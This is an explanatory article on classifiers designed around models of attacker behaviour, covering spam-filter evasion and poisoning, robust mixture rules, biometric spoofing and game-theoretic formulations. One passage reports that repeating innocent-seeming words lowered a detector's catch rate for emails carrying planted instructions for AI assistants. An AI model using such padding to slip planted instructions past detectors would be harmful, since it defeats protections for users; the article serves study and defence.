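# Classifiers built on predictions of attacker behaviour, and how they fail under attacks nobody predicted

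## Why does a classifier need a model of its attacker?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as emails into spam and legitimate mail, card payments into fraudulent and genuine ones, or fingerprints into the owner's and everybody else's. In each case, some of the people who supply the inputs want the program to misclassify them, and they change what they send until it does. One way to design for such people is to write down beforehand what they will do and build the classifier to withstand it. This prediction is called an attack model, and it includes everything the designer assumes about the attacker's goals, knowledge and means, and about how the attacker will change the data. Dalvi and colleagues tried the idea in 2004 by treating spam filtering as a game between filter and spammer. Biggio, Fumera and Roli turned it into a general design method in *Design of robust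 classifiers for adversarial environments* (2011).

### How a spam filter decides

A filter classifies each email using a list of measured properties, called features. *An Evaluation of Naive Bayesian Anti-Spam Filtering* (Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues, 2000) uses the simplest kind, in which each feature is 1 if a particular word occurs in the message and 0 if it does not. The designer also needs emails that people have already labelled. Some are training data, used to estimate the filter's parameters, and the rest are test data, held back to count its errors. Androutsopoulos and colleagues had 2,412 messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages that one of them had received. They split the collection into ten parts and, in each of ten runs, trained the filter on nine parts and tested it on the other.

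The miss rate is the share of spam that the filter accepts as legitimate, and the false alarm rate is the share of legitimate mail that it flags as spam. A designer can usually lower one by raising the other, and most people would rather delete some spam by hand than lose a legitimate message. When Androutsopoulos and colleagues treated the two errors as equally bad, their best filter missed about 17% of the spam. When they treated one false alarm as being as bad as 999 missed spams, the best filter raised no false alarms but missed over 36% of the spam.

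Their filter is a generative classifier, meaning that it contains a model of how each class produces its messages and picks the class that best explains the message at hand. Write x = (x₁, …, xₙ) for the features of a message. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the message is spam:

P(spam | x) = P(spam) · P(x | spam) / P(x)

In words: take the share of all mail that is spam, multiply it by how often spam looks exactly like this message, and divide by how often any mail does. Nobody can estimate P(x | spam) directly, because there are far too many possible combinations of words. The naive Bayes classifier gets round this by assuming that, within each class, words turn up independently of one another:

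P(x | spam) = P(x₁ | spam) · P(x₂ | spam) · … · P(xₙ | spam)

and likewise for legitimate mail. The assumption is plainly false (a message with "Nigerian" in it is more likely than most to mention a bank), but each factor is now something a program can count. The filter flags a message when spam is more than λ times as probable as legitimate mail, where λ is the number of misses that one false alarm is worth. P(x) appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves the likelihood ratio test:

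P(x | spam) / P(x | legit) > λ · P(legit) / P(spam)

The left-hand side is how many times more often spam produces such a message than legitimate mail does. Under the naive assumption, it is a product with one factor per word. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum of weights, positive for words typical of spam and negative for words typical of legitimate mail. If the probabilities are right, no other rule does better at the given costs.

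### The stationarity assumption

Those probabilities, and the error rates that the designer measures on test data, come from old mail. Both are useful only if later mail follows the same distribution as the collected mail. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2014) calls this the stationarity assumption.

The assumption that new data will follow the same distribution as the training data never holds exactly. In *"In vivo" spam filtering*, Fawcett examined a year's spam from one archive and found that some words became common and then disappeared. "Nigeria", "lagos" and "beneficiary" surged in week 18 of 2002, and "christmas" surged towards the end of the year. In another user's mail, the daily share of spam varied between 32% and 90% within a month. This ordinary drift makes a filter's estimates less accurate, and the usual remedy is to retrain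 on recent mail, but the drift would have happened even without a filter.

A spammer's reaction to the filter is a different kind of change. Sethi and Kantardzic (2018), in *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*, point out that only the malicious inputs change, that how they change depends on the classifier in use, and that the change matters only if it makes that classifier perform worse. Spammers facing a different filter will alter different words. The designer's choice of filter therefore partly determines what mail it will later receive, and an archive that predates the filter cannot contain that mail.

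A spammer can get a message past the filter with either of two simple tricks. Suppose, with invented figures, that "viagra" occurs in one spam message in ten and one legitimate message in a thousand, so its presence multiplies the odds of spam by 100. "Minutes" and "agenda" each occur in one legitimate message in ten and one spam message in a hundred, so each divides the odds by 10. Assume also that half of all mail is spam and λ is 9, and ignore the small effect of absent words. A message containing "viagra" has odds of 100 to 1 and goes to the spam folder. If the spammer writes "v1agra" instead, a word that isn't in the training data, the factor of 100 disappears, the odds fall to about even, and the message passes. If the spammer keeps "viagra" but adds "minutes" and "agenda" at the bottom, the odds are 100 × 1/10 × 1/10 = 1, and the message also passes. The filter is still working as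 built in both cases, and its counts are still correct for last month's mail.

Real spammers were using both tricks twenty years ago. Fawcett collected specimens such as "v.ia.g.ra", along with words split by invisible formatting code, so that a reader saw "click here" but the filter's word list contained neither word. Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), measured how well the second trick, adding good words, worked. They trained a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. The maximum entropy filter fits the boundary between the classes directly, without modelling how either class of mail is produced. They then worked out how many added words would get half of the blocked spam through.

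Adding random dictionary words to spam made it easier to catch, probably because so much spam already contained random words. Words common in ordinary English but rare in spam worked much better. With the best word list for each filter, 112 words were enough against naive Bayes and 149 against maximum entropy. A spammer who could send test messages and see which ones arrived needed even fewer. The spammer starts with a message that only just counts as spam, adds one dictionary word, checks whether the message now passes, and then tries the next word. A refined version, which also ranked the words by strength, reduced the numbers to 29 for naive Bayes and 9 for maximum entropy, but required more than 60,000 test messages. The maximum entropy filter was the better one on unaltered mail, with 31% fewer misses, but it was much easier to beat once the spammer could probe it.

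Both tricks are still in use. Cisco Talos' *Too salty to handle*, on emails collected up to 2025, describes zero-width characters between the letters of a brand name and innocent sentences in type too small to see. Barracuda's *Technique developed to evade traditional spam filters* (2026) reports over a million phishing emails with such hidden text between April and July, though Barracuda sells protection against them. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) reports that well-chosen words still work better than random ones, in this case against a detector for emails that carry planted instructions for AI assistants. Adding random harmless text did not lower the detection rate, but repeating words that the detector treated as strong signs of innocence, such as "please", "design" and "minutes", did.

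### Evasion, poisoning and false alarms

Misspelling and padding are evasion attacks, in which the spammer changes a malicious message but leaves the trained filter unchanged. In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with the data from which the filter learns. Both kinds of attacker usually want to get spam into the inbox, but some want the filter to block legitimate mail.

Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed in 2008 that an attacker can poison a spam filter's training data so that the filter misclassifies legitimate mail. They attacked SpamBayes, a widely used filter, with spam emails that each contained an entire English dictionary of 98,568 words. Because these emails entered the training data as spam, the spam scores of ordinary words rose, and the filter began to misclassify legitimate mail. About a hundred such emails in a training set of 10,000 made the filter hardly worth using,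 and a user who switches it off sees all the spam. A firm could also send a customer spam containing words it expects in a competitor's bid, so that the filter learns to block the bid. Counting the attack emails as 1% of the training set somewhat understates the size of the attack, because each email is enormous. At 2% of the messages, they contained seven times as many words as the original training set.

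Attackers can also poison training data to get malicious input accepted. Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011) describe in *Adversarial Machine Learning* how an attacker can feed junk traffic to a network monitor during training so that it later overlooks a real attack. The spammers they knew of mostly used evasion. NIST, the US standards institute, calls an evasion attack that gets spam accepted an "integrity violation", and an attack that makes the service unusable for others an "availability breakdown" (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025, *Adversarial Machine Learning*).

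### Waiting for the attack, or anticipating it

Filter designers have mostly waited for spammers to act before responding. Early filters looked for subject lines like "MAKE MONEY FAST!", and later ones scanned the body for "viagra". When spammers broke up the words with punctuation, some filters stripped the punctuation out and counted it as further evidence of spam. In this reactive arms race, each side studies the other's last move before repairing the filter or changing the attack.

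Retraining can work well. Under the strongest attack that Lowd and Meek tried, the maximum entropy filter let through 99.9% of the spam it had previously blocked. After they retrained it with 5,000 more messages, given extra weight, in which the spam carried the added words, it blocked as much as it had before the attack. However, the spam in that test came from the same attack as the spam in the retraining set. Against a spammer who keeps looking for new words, success depends on whether the spammer or the filter adapts faster, and Lowd and Meek write that they "assume (and hope!)" it is the filter. Retraining also carries a risk, since it is how the dictionary emails get into SpamBayes.

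In the proactive alternative, the designer plays the attacker before release. The designer picks the likely attacks, simulates them, changes the design where it fails, and repeats the process. Biggio and colleagues claim that attackers then need more time and skill for each step, so the classifier should last longer between repairs, though the arms race does not end.

### What an attack model has to specify

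To simulate an attack, the designer has to specify the attacker's goal, knowledge, capability and strategy, the four parts of the model described by Biggio and colleagues. The goal is what the attacker wants to achieve, such as getting as much spam as possible through, or one particular message. Knowledge is what the attacker knows about the training data, the features, the type of classifier and its exact weights, and whether they can observe its decisions. Capability is whether the attacker can influence the training data, how many messages they control, and which features they can change and by how much, given that a spam email still has to sell something afterwards. The designer assumes the attacker is rational, so the strategy is whichever change to the data best serves the goal, given the attacker's knowledge and capability.

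For a spam filter the whole exercise fits in a few lines. Let the filter compute a score

g(x) = w₀ + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ

and accept the message if the score is below zero. Assume a spammer who wants as much spam as possible accepted, knows every weight, and can change up to a fixed number of words in each message. The best strategy is to go down the vocabulary from the largest weight to the smallest, whatever its sign, misspelling each word that is present and has a positive weight and adding each word that is absent and has a negative one, until the allowance runs out.

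Biggio and colleagues ran this attack against eight filters, which combined two learning methods with four vocabulary sizes. They trained the filters on 10,000 emails from a public collection and tested them on the next 10,000. The eight performed so similarly on unaltered mail that a designer could have picked any of them. Under attack, all eight accepted every spam message once the attacker had changed between 30 and 50 words, depending on the filter. This is close to a worst case, since few real spammers know every weight, but testing on unaltered mail did not reveal the weakness.

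Beyond testing, a designer can give each altered message a probability. These probabilities form an attack distribution, which is the set of probabilities an attack model assigns to the inputs attackers might send. The designer can use this distribution directly in the P(x | spam) term of the likelihood ratio test. The classifier is then prepared for attacks that have not happened yet, provided they resemble the ones in the model.

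Attackers may not behave as a classifier's designers predict. By the mid-2000s, everyone who built spam filters knew that spammers misspelled words and added extra ones. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) recounts that in 2005 spammers began to put the whole message in an attached image, which left word-counting filters with no spam words to count. Designers responded with software that extracts text from images, and spammers then covered the images with random noise. A model of word changes, however carefully built, would have given these images zero probability, so they were an unmodelled attack.

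## How does the 2011 model of Biggio, Fumera and Roli work?

The 2011 method of Biggio and colleagues splits the malicious class into altered inputs, which somebody has changed to fool the classifier, and unaltered ones. The likelihood ratio test has to cover both because, for example, even if spammers start misspelling words as the designer expects, some will keep sending the old kind of spam. The designer estimates the distribution of unaltered inputs from collected data, guesses the distribution of altered inputs, and decides how much weight to give each.

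### A hidden variable for attacks

Y stands for the class of an input, either L (legitimate) or M (malicious), and X for its features. The model adds a variable A, which is T (true) if an attacker has manipulated the input and F (false) otherwise. A is hidden because one can't tell from an email alone whether its sender wrote "v1agra" to get past the filter or by mistake.

The model treats each input as the outcome of three random draws. The first settles its class. The second settles whether somebody manipulates it, which may depend on the class. The third settles its features, which may depend on both. Multiplying the probabilities gives

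P(X, Y, A) = P(Y) · P(A | Y) · P(X | Y, A)

The filter sees only X, so it has to allow for both values of A. For malicious inputs this means adding up the two cases, each weighted by how often it occurs:

P(X | M) = P(X | M, A=T) · P(A=T | M) + P(X | M, A=F) · P(A=F | M)

Statisticians call such a weighted sum a mixture. P(A=T | M), written π from here on, is the share of malicious inputs that attackers manipulate. P(X | M, A=T), written q(X), is the attack distribution, which the designer has to supply. P(X | M, A=F) is the distribution of malicious inputs that nobody has manipulated. The stationarity assumption still applies to these inputs, so the designer can estimate their distribution from the archive. That estimate is written P₀(X | M).

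With equal priors and equal error costs, the filter flags a message x when

π · q(x) + (1 − π) · P₀(x | M) > P(x | L)

If π is zero, this is the plain likelihood ratio test. Biggio and colleagues concentrate on generative classifiers. The method suits these because, unlike a maximum entropy filter, they contain P(X | M) as a separate part that the designer can replace.

The legitimate class could have a mixture of its own, but the designer normally sets P(A=T | L) to zero, because spammers don't write other people's legitimate mail and genuine users have little reason to present a fake finger to a sensor. Under this assumption, manipulation cannot change the false alarm rate of a finished classifier. The designer can therefore fix that rate on ordinary legitimate data, and an evasion attack will raise only the miss rate. The assumption is reasonable but can fail. For example, a pharmacy whose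 order confirmations keep going to spam folders has good reason to reword them, and its mail will then no longer match the archive.

### A filter with two features

A small filter with invented probabilities illustrates the effect of the mixture. The filter checks whether a message contains a certain spam word and whether it contains any of a few ordinary work words. The two features are independent within each class. In legitimate mail, the spam word appears with probability 0.05 and at least one work word with probability 0.8. In spam, these probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1.

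Four kinds of message are possible. The table gives the probability of each in legitimate mail, in old spam, in spam whose senders all disguise the spam word, and in an equal mixture of old and disguised spam.

| The message contains | Legitimate mail | Old spam | Disguised spam | Mixture, π = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both the spam word and work words | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.045 |
| only the spam word | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0 | 0.405 |
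| only work words | 0.76 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.055 |
| neither | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.495 |

The plain rule flags messages that are more likely to appear in old spam than in legitimate mail. In this example, it flags every message that contains the spam word. It catches 90% of old spam and wrongly flags 5% of legitimate mail. If every spammer disguises the word, the rule catches no spam.

The robust rule compares the mixture with legitimate mail. A message with neither kind of word now has a probability of 0.495 under the mixture and 0.19 under legitimate mail, because most disguised spam contains neither. The filter therefore flags it, along with everything it flagged before. It catches 90% of disguised spam and 99% of old spam, but it also flags the 19% of legitimate mail that contains neither kind of word. False alarms rise from 5% to 24%, which would be too many in practice. A real filter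 uses thousands of words instead of two features and can separate the classes much better, but it too gains protection against disguised spam by flagging more of the legitimate messages that resemble it.

### How much of the spam to treat as attacks

The share π determines how far the filter goes in that direction. In the example, the filter begins to flag messages with neither kind of word once π passes about 0.12. If less than 12% of spam is actually disguised, the plain rule is better, because the harm from extra false alarms outweighs the benefit of catching more spam.

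With no disguised spam, the average of the two error rates is 7.5% for the plain rule and 12.5% for the robust rule. If spammers disguise everything, the averages are 52.5% and 17%. Preparing for an attack that never comes therefore raises the average error by five percentage points, while failing to prepare for one that does come raises it by more than 35. This is a good reason to overestimate the attack when the two kinds of error are equally bad, and a weaker one when a false alarm is worse than a miss.

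Setting π too high also causes errors. Above about 0.56, the filter stops flagging messages that contain both the spam word and work words. Under the model's assumptions, most spam now hides the word, so when the word appears openly next to work words, the sender is more likely to be legitimate. False alarms drop to 20%, but 9% of old spam gets through that the plain rule would have caught. Raising π therefore makes the filter more likely to flag the predicted attack but less likely to flag the attacks already in the archive.

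Biggio, Fumera and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical Meta-Analysis of Presentation Attacks for Secure Multibiometric Systems*, write the quantity that the designer is trying to keep low as a weighted average:

overall miss rate = (1 − π) · miss rate on unaltered inputs + π · miss rate on altered inputs

If the designer expects several kinds of attack, each gets its own term and share in the average. The designer then picks the rule that minimises this average while keeping false alarms under a chosen limit, which is 2% in Biggio and colleagues' biometric example. They assume that half of all impostors use no fakes, a quarter use a fake fingerprint and a quarter use a fake face. These shares describe what a cautious designer might want to guard against and do not come from a count of real impostors. Formally π is a forecast, but designers without such a count can only use it to express how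 much protection they want.

### The uniform attack distribution

The designer still needs q(X), the distribution of altered inputs. In the 2011 method, a designer who has no idea what attackers will do can use a uniform distribution, which gives every possible input the same probability. Biggio and colleagues later described this as the agnostic choice.

In the two-feature filter, a uniform attack distribution gives each of the four kinds of message a probability of 0.25. The mixture for a message with neither kind of word is then 0.25π + 0.09(1 − π), which exceeds 0.19 when π is greater than 0.625. Above that value, the filter is identical to the one whose designer predicted the disguised word exactly, with 24% false alarms and 90% of the disguised spam caught. The other three kinds of message are classified as before, whatever the value of π.

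A designer who knows nothing about the attack therefore gets less protection. One who correctly expected the disguise needed a share of only 0.12 to be protected against it. With the uniform distribution and a share of 0.5, the mixture for the crucial message is 0.17, which is below 0.19, so the filter follows the plain rule and misses all the disguised spam. The uniform distribution puts three quarters of its probability on messages that this attacker will mostly not send.

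The uniform term is useful because it gives spam a minimum probability everywhere in the feature space. Old spam was rare in some parts of that space only because spammers had no need to go there, but a plain filter treats the rarity as evidence that a message is legitimate. When the uniform term's share is 1, the old spam has no effect, and the filter accepts only messages that are sufficiently common in legitimate mail. Its accept region then fits closely around legitimate mail instead of including everything that doesn't look like known spam. Biggio and colleagues likewise explain that robust rules work in biometrics because the boundary encloses the genuine users more tightly. They add that these rules perform worse when nobody is attacking.

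However, a uniform distribution is less neutral than it looks, because it depends on how the designer sets up the features. If the filter records three work words separately, instead of recording only whether any of them occurs, there are 16 possible messages. The uniform distribution then gives the message with no spam word and no work words a probability of only 1/16, or 0.0625. Its probability among old spam is 0.09, so the mixture can never give it more than 0.09, whatever share the designer picks. That is below 0.19, so nine in ten disguised spam messages get through, even though the spammers have not changed what they do. The problem is worse with a vocabulary of thousands of words, because a uniform distribution over whole messages implies that attack emails each contain about half the vocabulary. A designer can instead apply the uniform assumption to one feature at a time, as the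 biometric version does.

### Fingerprints, faces and perfect fakes

Some access control systems require both a fingerprint and a face. For each trait, a program called a matcher compares the sensor reading with a stored record of the claimed person and produces a score, which is higher for a closer match. A fusion rule combines the two scores into one decision. Many engineers believed that such systems were harder to fool than those with a single sensor, because an impostor would have to fake both traits.

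The features are now the fingerprint score f and the face score g. If the scores are independent within each class, the likelihood ratio is a product of two factors, and the system accepts the person when the product reaches a threshold t:

[P(f | genuine) / P(f | impostor)] · [P(g | genuine) / P(g | impostor)] ≥ t

The weakness is the multiplication, which lets a strong match on one trait outweigh a mismatch on the other. Suppose a fingerprint score is 10,000 times as common among genuine users as among impostors, and a face score is 50 times as common among impostors as among genuine users. The product is 10,000 / 50 = 200, so with t at 1 the system accepts the person, even though the face probably belongs to somebody else. The calculation is sound when impostors use their own fingers, but the system can wrongly accept an impostor who has a good copy of the right fingerprint.

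In 2014 Biggio and colleagues measured how serious this problem could be, using a public NIST collection with the scores of 517 people. For each matcher, every person has one genuine score and 516 impostor scores, one against each of the others. The system learned its score distributions from 80% of the data. For the remaining 20%, they set a threshold at which it accepted 90% of genuine users and one impostor in a thousand. They then simulated perfect fakes by replacing an impostor's score on one trait with a score from a genuine user. The system accepted one impostor in ten with a fake face and about seven in ten with a fake fingerprint. They acknowledge that real fakes are unlikely to be that good, so these figures are closer to an upper limit than a forecast.

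The mixture limits how much a single trait can contribute. If only the fingerprint is at risk, the designer replaces P(f | impostor) with

(1 − π) · P₀(f | impostor) + π · q(f)

where q(f) is the assumed distribution of the scores that fakes produce. One choice of q comes from Rodrigues, Ling and Govindaraju, in *Robustness of multimodal biometric fusion methods against spoof attacks*, who proposed an "extended" likelihood ratio in 2009. They assume that a successful fake scores exactly as a genuine finger would. With π at 0.1, the fingerprint's factor in the example falls from 10,000 to about 10. Under this assumption it can never exceed 1/π, however close the match. The product becomes 10 / 50 = 0.2, and the door stays shut.

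The uniform rule of Biggio and colleagues treats all scores from 0 to 1 as equally likely for a fake, with a density of 1 everywhere, so it doesn't require a guess about how good the fakes are. If genuine users have a density of 3 at the observed score, the fingerprint's factor falls to about 30 and the product to 0.6. The door stays shut, but by a smaller margin. Here too the uniform distribution gives less protection than a correct guess would, because it assigns some of the probability to poor fakes that would never have got anybody in.

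The two rules also differ in how the designer arrives at the shares. Rodrigues and colleagues wanted the rule to take account of how secure each matcher is in itself. As Biggio and colleagues set out the formulas, r is the probability that an impostor tries any fake at all, divided equally among a fake fingerprint, a fake face and both. Each matcher also has a number c, the probability that a fake presented to it fails. A fake fingerprint can be the only successful fake in two ways: the impostor tried nothing else, or tried both and the face failed. The share for that case is therefore

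(r/3) · (1 − c₁) · (1 + c₂)

where c₁ belongs to the fingerprint matcher and c₂ to the face matcher. Once the designer has worked out all these shares, the extended rule is a special case of the 2011 model, with one hidden variable per matcher and perfect fakes as the attack distribution.

In 2011, Biggio and colleagues tried their method on two case studies, biometric identity verification and spam filtering. In 2014 they called the outcome "encouraging preliminary results", which seems a fair description.

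A comparison that Biggio and colleagues published in 2016 gives a better idea of how many more impostors the uniform and extended rules accept when nobody uses fakes. With false alarms fixed at 2%, the plain likelihood ratio accepted almost no impostors, the uniform rule 0.1% and the extended rule 0.4%. That is a small drawback if the protection works, but actual fake fingerprints got past the uniform rule 47% of the time and the extended rule 50%, compared with 38% for the plain one. These results varied widely from run to run.

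### The 2014 version: training data and simulated attacks

The mixture described so far covers only evasion. In 2014, Biggio and colleagues extended it to poisoning by using separate distributions for the training data and the data the classifier receives in use, each with its own P(Y), P(A | Y) and P(X | Y, A). Any of these that the attack does not change keeps the value estimated from the collected data. Evasion changes only the features of malicious inputs in use. Poisoning changes the training distribution, and this can include P(Y), because adding malicious inputs to the training data increases their share of it.

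The 2014 version also doesn't require the designer to write the attack distribution as a formula, which nobody can do for most real attacks. The designer can instead write a program that alters collected spam as a spammer might, and use the resulting messages in place of q(X). To build a training or test set, the designer draws a class for each item, then draws whether it is an attack, and then picks at random, with replacement, from the messages of that kind. The set can be as large as needed and has the assumed share of attacks.

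A program that simulates attacks by altering each spam message in one fixed way cannot produce more distinct attacks than there are spam messages in the archive. In some poisoning attacks, each new item depends on what the training set already contains, so the program has to add items one at a time. But the method no longer needs a generative classifier. A designer can add simulated attacks to the training data of any learning program, including one that fits the boundary directly.

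Biggio and colleagues demonstrated the poisoning version on a network monitor. The monitor learns what normal web traffic looks like and raises an alarm at anything unusual. It describes each packet by how often each of the 256 byte values occurs in it. Because normal traffic changes, the monitor regularly retrains on recent traffic, and an attacker can slip packets into that traffic. Shuffling the bytes of a malicious packet keeps its byte counts the same but makes it harmless, so nothing removes it from the training data. The monitor then learns to treat those counts as normal, so the real intrusion, which has the same counts, also looks normal.

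They trained the monitor on 20,000 legitimate packets and added attack packets until these made up half of the training set. The test set held 20,000 legitimate packets from the next day and 205 malicious ones. They compared two settings of a parameter that controls how widely the monitor generalises from each training packet. The narrow setting did slightly better on clean data, so a designer who tested only on clean data would have chosen it. Once about 1% of the training packets were attacks, it did worse than the broad setting, and its performance fell quickly as that share grew, because the monitor in effect memorised each attack packet and accepted anything that resembled it. The broad setting's performance hardly changed until the attacker supplied more than 30% of the training data.

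The same kind of test helped to choose among the eight spam filters that performed almost equally well on unaltered mail. As the number of altered words grew, logistic regression with 20,000 words performed clearly better than the other seven, though the ranking could change under a different attack.

### How accurate do the predictions have to be?

An obvious complaint about the whole approach is that it only works if the designer predicts the attack correctly. In one sense this is true. Biggio and colleagues state that each robust rule is optimal only if attacks follow the mixture assumed in its design, and they include their own rules in this. But a rule can be useful without being optimal, and the inequality that defines the filter shows how much error it can tolerate. The filter flags an input x whenever

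π · q(x) > P(x | L) − (1 − π) · P₀(x | M)

The filter depends only on which side of the line each input falls on. In the two-feature example with π at 0.5, any attack probability above 0.29 for the message with neither kind of word produces the same filter, so a designer who chose 0.3 would get the same result as one who chose the correct 0.9. If the designer knows the attack, any share between 0.13 and 0.55 also produces that filter. The numbers can be badly wrong as long as the designer gives enough probability to the inputs that attackers will send.

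Whether the filter can flag a type of message depends on how common that type is in legitimate mail. Messages with work words and no spam word make up 76% of legitimate mail, and with π at 0.5, no attack distribution could make the filter flag them. A spammer who hides the spam word and adds work words therefore gets through.

The uniform distribution partly answers the complaint. The designer no longer has to predict which inputs attackers will send, but must still make other predictions. The designer chooses the features, and the filter can detect only changes that affect them. Even a uniform distribution over words doesn't cover a spammer who moves the text into an image. The designer also predicts at what stage the attack will come. A filter built to withstand disguised words has no protection against dictionary emails in its training data unless the designer has modelled poisoning too.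 Finally, the designer sets P(A=T | L) to zero, which assumes that legitimate senders will carry on as before.

The designer also has to predict π, the share of spam that is disguised, but no fixed value can describe spammers who choose their behaviour after looking at the filter. The robust version of the two-feature filter lets through 1% of old spam and 10% of disguised spam, so sensible spammers will disguise everything and the true share will move towards 1. If the designer responds by setting π to 1, the best rule against fully disguised spam flags only messages with neither kind of word. Spammers can then go back to the old spam, and 91% of it will get through.

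## Can the attack be worked out from the attacker's interests?

If spammers look at the filter before deciding what to send, a designer who knows their interests can try to calculate the attack instead of guessing values for π and q(X). Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues did this for a naive Bayes filter in *Adversarial Classification* (2004). They assigned values to what the spammer gains from an accepted spam and what the spammer loses by making each change to a message. Together with the filter's weights, these values determine which messages the spammer will alter and how.

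### Gains and costs on both sides

Each side has a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to outcomes that are better for that side. The designer's utility, U_C(decision, y), depends on the filter's decision and the message's true class y. It is positive for a correct decision and negative for an error. Measuring a feature may also have a cost for the designer, although in spam filtering this cost is close to zero. The spammer's utility, U_A(decision, y), is higher when the filter accepts a spam than when it blocks one. The spammer's cost of changing message x into x′ is W(x, x′), the sum of the costs of the individual changes.

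If C is the filter and A(x) is what the spammer sends in place of x, each side tries to make its own average as large as possible:

designer: average of U_C(C(A(x)), y) − measurement costs

spammer: average of U_A(C(A(x)), y) − W(x, A(x))

The designer's and spammer's interests conflict, but they aren't exact opposites. A false alarm hurts the designer and earns the spammer nothing. Each added word costs the spammer money that the designer doesn't receive. Such a spammer seeks profit rather than maximum damage, and leaves a message alone if altering it would cost more than it earns.

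### The cheapest change that works

To get a flagged message accepted, the spammer has to bring its total of word weights down to the filter's threshold. Each possible change lowers the total by some amount and costs something, so the spammer looks for the cheapest set of changes that is enough. Finding that set exactly is a form of the knapsack problem, which can take impossibly long with a large vocabulary, but Dalvi and colleagues could get as close to the answer as they liked by rounding the weights. They call the result the minimum cost camouflage, MCC(x). The spammer's rule is then

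A(x) = MCC(x) if the filter flags x and W(x, MCC(x)) < ΔU_A

A(x) = x otherwise

where ΔU_A is how much more an accepted spam is worth to the spammer than a blocked one.

The plain version of the two-feature filter from the last section flags every message containing the spam word. If disguising the word costs the spammer 1, an accepted message earns 3, and no other change is possible, the spammer disguises every message that contains the word, because disguising always works and leaves a profit of 2. If an accepted message earned only 0.5, the spammer would disguise nothing. The designer no longer has to choose π, because the cost of disguising and the earnings from an accepted message determine it. It is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second.

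### The filter's reply

The designer can now work out what spam will look like after the attack:

P_A(x′ | spam) = sum of P(x | spam) over every x for which A(x) = x′

This adds up the probabilities of all the original messages that the spammer would turn into x′, including x′ itself if the spammer would send it unaltered. In the example, 9% of old spam had neither kind of word. Another 81% had only the spam word and would have neither once disguised, so the total is 90%. The designer replaces P(x | spam) with P_A and leaves the rest of the decision rule unchanged. With a real vocabulary there are too many possible originals to list, so Dalvi and colleagues used a lower bound on the sum, built from originals that differ from x′ in a single feature. They found that this worked well in practice.

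The calculation relies on several assumptions:

- Both sides know all the costs and gains, and the spammer knows the plain filter's probabilities.
- The spammer believes that the filter is the plain one, and the designer knows this.
- The spammer always makes the best change available.
- Nobody has tampered with the training data, and nobody alters legitimate mail.
- Changing a feature in two steps is never cheaper than changing it directly.

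Game theorists usually assume common knowledge, meaning that each side knows the other's costs, gains and beliefs. In Dalvi and colleagues' model, though, the spammer is wrong only about the filter, and the designer exploits the mistake. They concede that real opponents are unlikely to know each other's costs and gains, but think that each could make a rough guess.

### What happened on Ling-Spam

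They tested the method on Ling-Spam, the mailing-list collection that Androutsopoulos and colleagues had used, with 481 spams. The spammer gained 20 points for each accepted spam and lost points for changing it. In the first attack, each added word lost the spammer 1 point, so about 20 words could be added before the loss outweighed the gain. In the second, the loss depended on the length of the added words, and the limit was about 200 characters. In the third, the spammer could only replace words with synonyms from a dictionary database, losing 1 point per swap. (Later work on feature cross-substitution studies such swaps more generally.) The table gives the number of spams missed when a false alarm was counted as ten times as bad as a miss.

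| Attack | Missed by plain naive Bayes | Missed by the adversary-aware filter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | not reported |
| Adding words | 481 | 93 |
| Adding words, priced by length | 477 | 94 |
| Swapping synonyms | 408 | 164 |

Against added words, the adversary-aware filter did as well as the plain filter had done before the attack. Replacing words with synonyms still got about a third of the spam past the adversary-aware filter, compared with 85% for the plain one. The plain filter raised two false alarms throughout, and the adversary-aware filter raised none or one.

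In each row, however, the designer had built the filter for that attack, with the right list of changes, the right prices and the right allowance. The test spam came from the same algorithm that the filter assumed. Dalvi and colleagues didn't test the word-adding defence against synonyms, or the reverse. They did train on Ling-Spam and test on a different email collection, and the results were only slightly worse than when they trained on that second collection. This tested ordinary drift, with a spammer who still behaved as predicted.

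They also left out the simplest departure from the model, a spammer who alters nothing. According to the formula, the adversary-aware filter should accept the 387 unaltered spams that the plain filter caught. The word-adding spammer could disguise every one of them, so under the model none would be sent unaltered, and their probability as spam is zero. The same reasoning explains the drop in false alarms, because legitimate messages that look like undisguised spam now pass too.

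### The repeated game

A spammer will eventually notice that the filter has changed. Dalvi and colleagues simulated this in repeated rounds. In each round, the spammer trained a new naive Bayes filter on the current filter's decisions and attacked that copy, and the designer then calculated a new reply. The adversary-aware filter did better than the plain one in every round, but the game never settled, with the designer's utility alternating between two values.

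The cycle arose from the words the spammer added. They counted as signs of legitimate mail at first, but then appeared in so much spam that they stopped counting, so the spammer dropped them. Once they had disappeared from spam, they became signs of legitimate mail again, and the spammer went back to them.

Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, object that the 2004 method lets each side adapt only once. The usual alternative is to look for an equilibrium, a pair of choices that neither side has a reason to abandon. Kantarcıoğlu, Xi and Clifton (2010), in *Classifier evaluation and attribute selection against active adversaries*, describe a detector that raises an alarm when a computer sends too many emails a day. The author of spam-sending malware can stay under the limit by sending fewer emails, but then earns less. If the designer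 responds by lowering the limit, the detector flags more innocent machines. At some point neither side gains by changing the limit or the number of emails any further.

Dalvi and colleagues had considered looking for equilibria but decided against it. Ten yes-or-no features give 1,024 possible messages and 2¹⁰²⁴ possible filters, which is far too many to search. They also thought it highly unrealistic to expect a spammer to play optimally, and pointed out that standard game theory offers no guidance when the opponent plays badly. Later methods make the search manageable by restricting what each side can do.

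### When the attacker moves first

In a Stackelberg game, one side commits itself and the other responds after seeing the choice. Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues put the attacker first. The attacker picks a way of altering the malicious inputs, and the designer retrains the classifier on the result. A rational attacker foresees the retraining and picks the alteration that earns most after it. Each altered input that gets through earns

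max(k − a · size of the change, 0)

where k is what an unaltered one would earn and a is how fast the earnings fall as the change grows.

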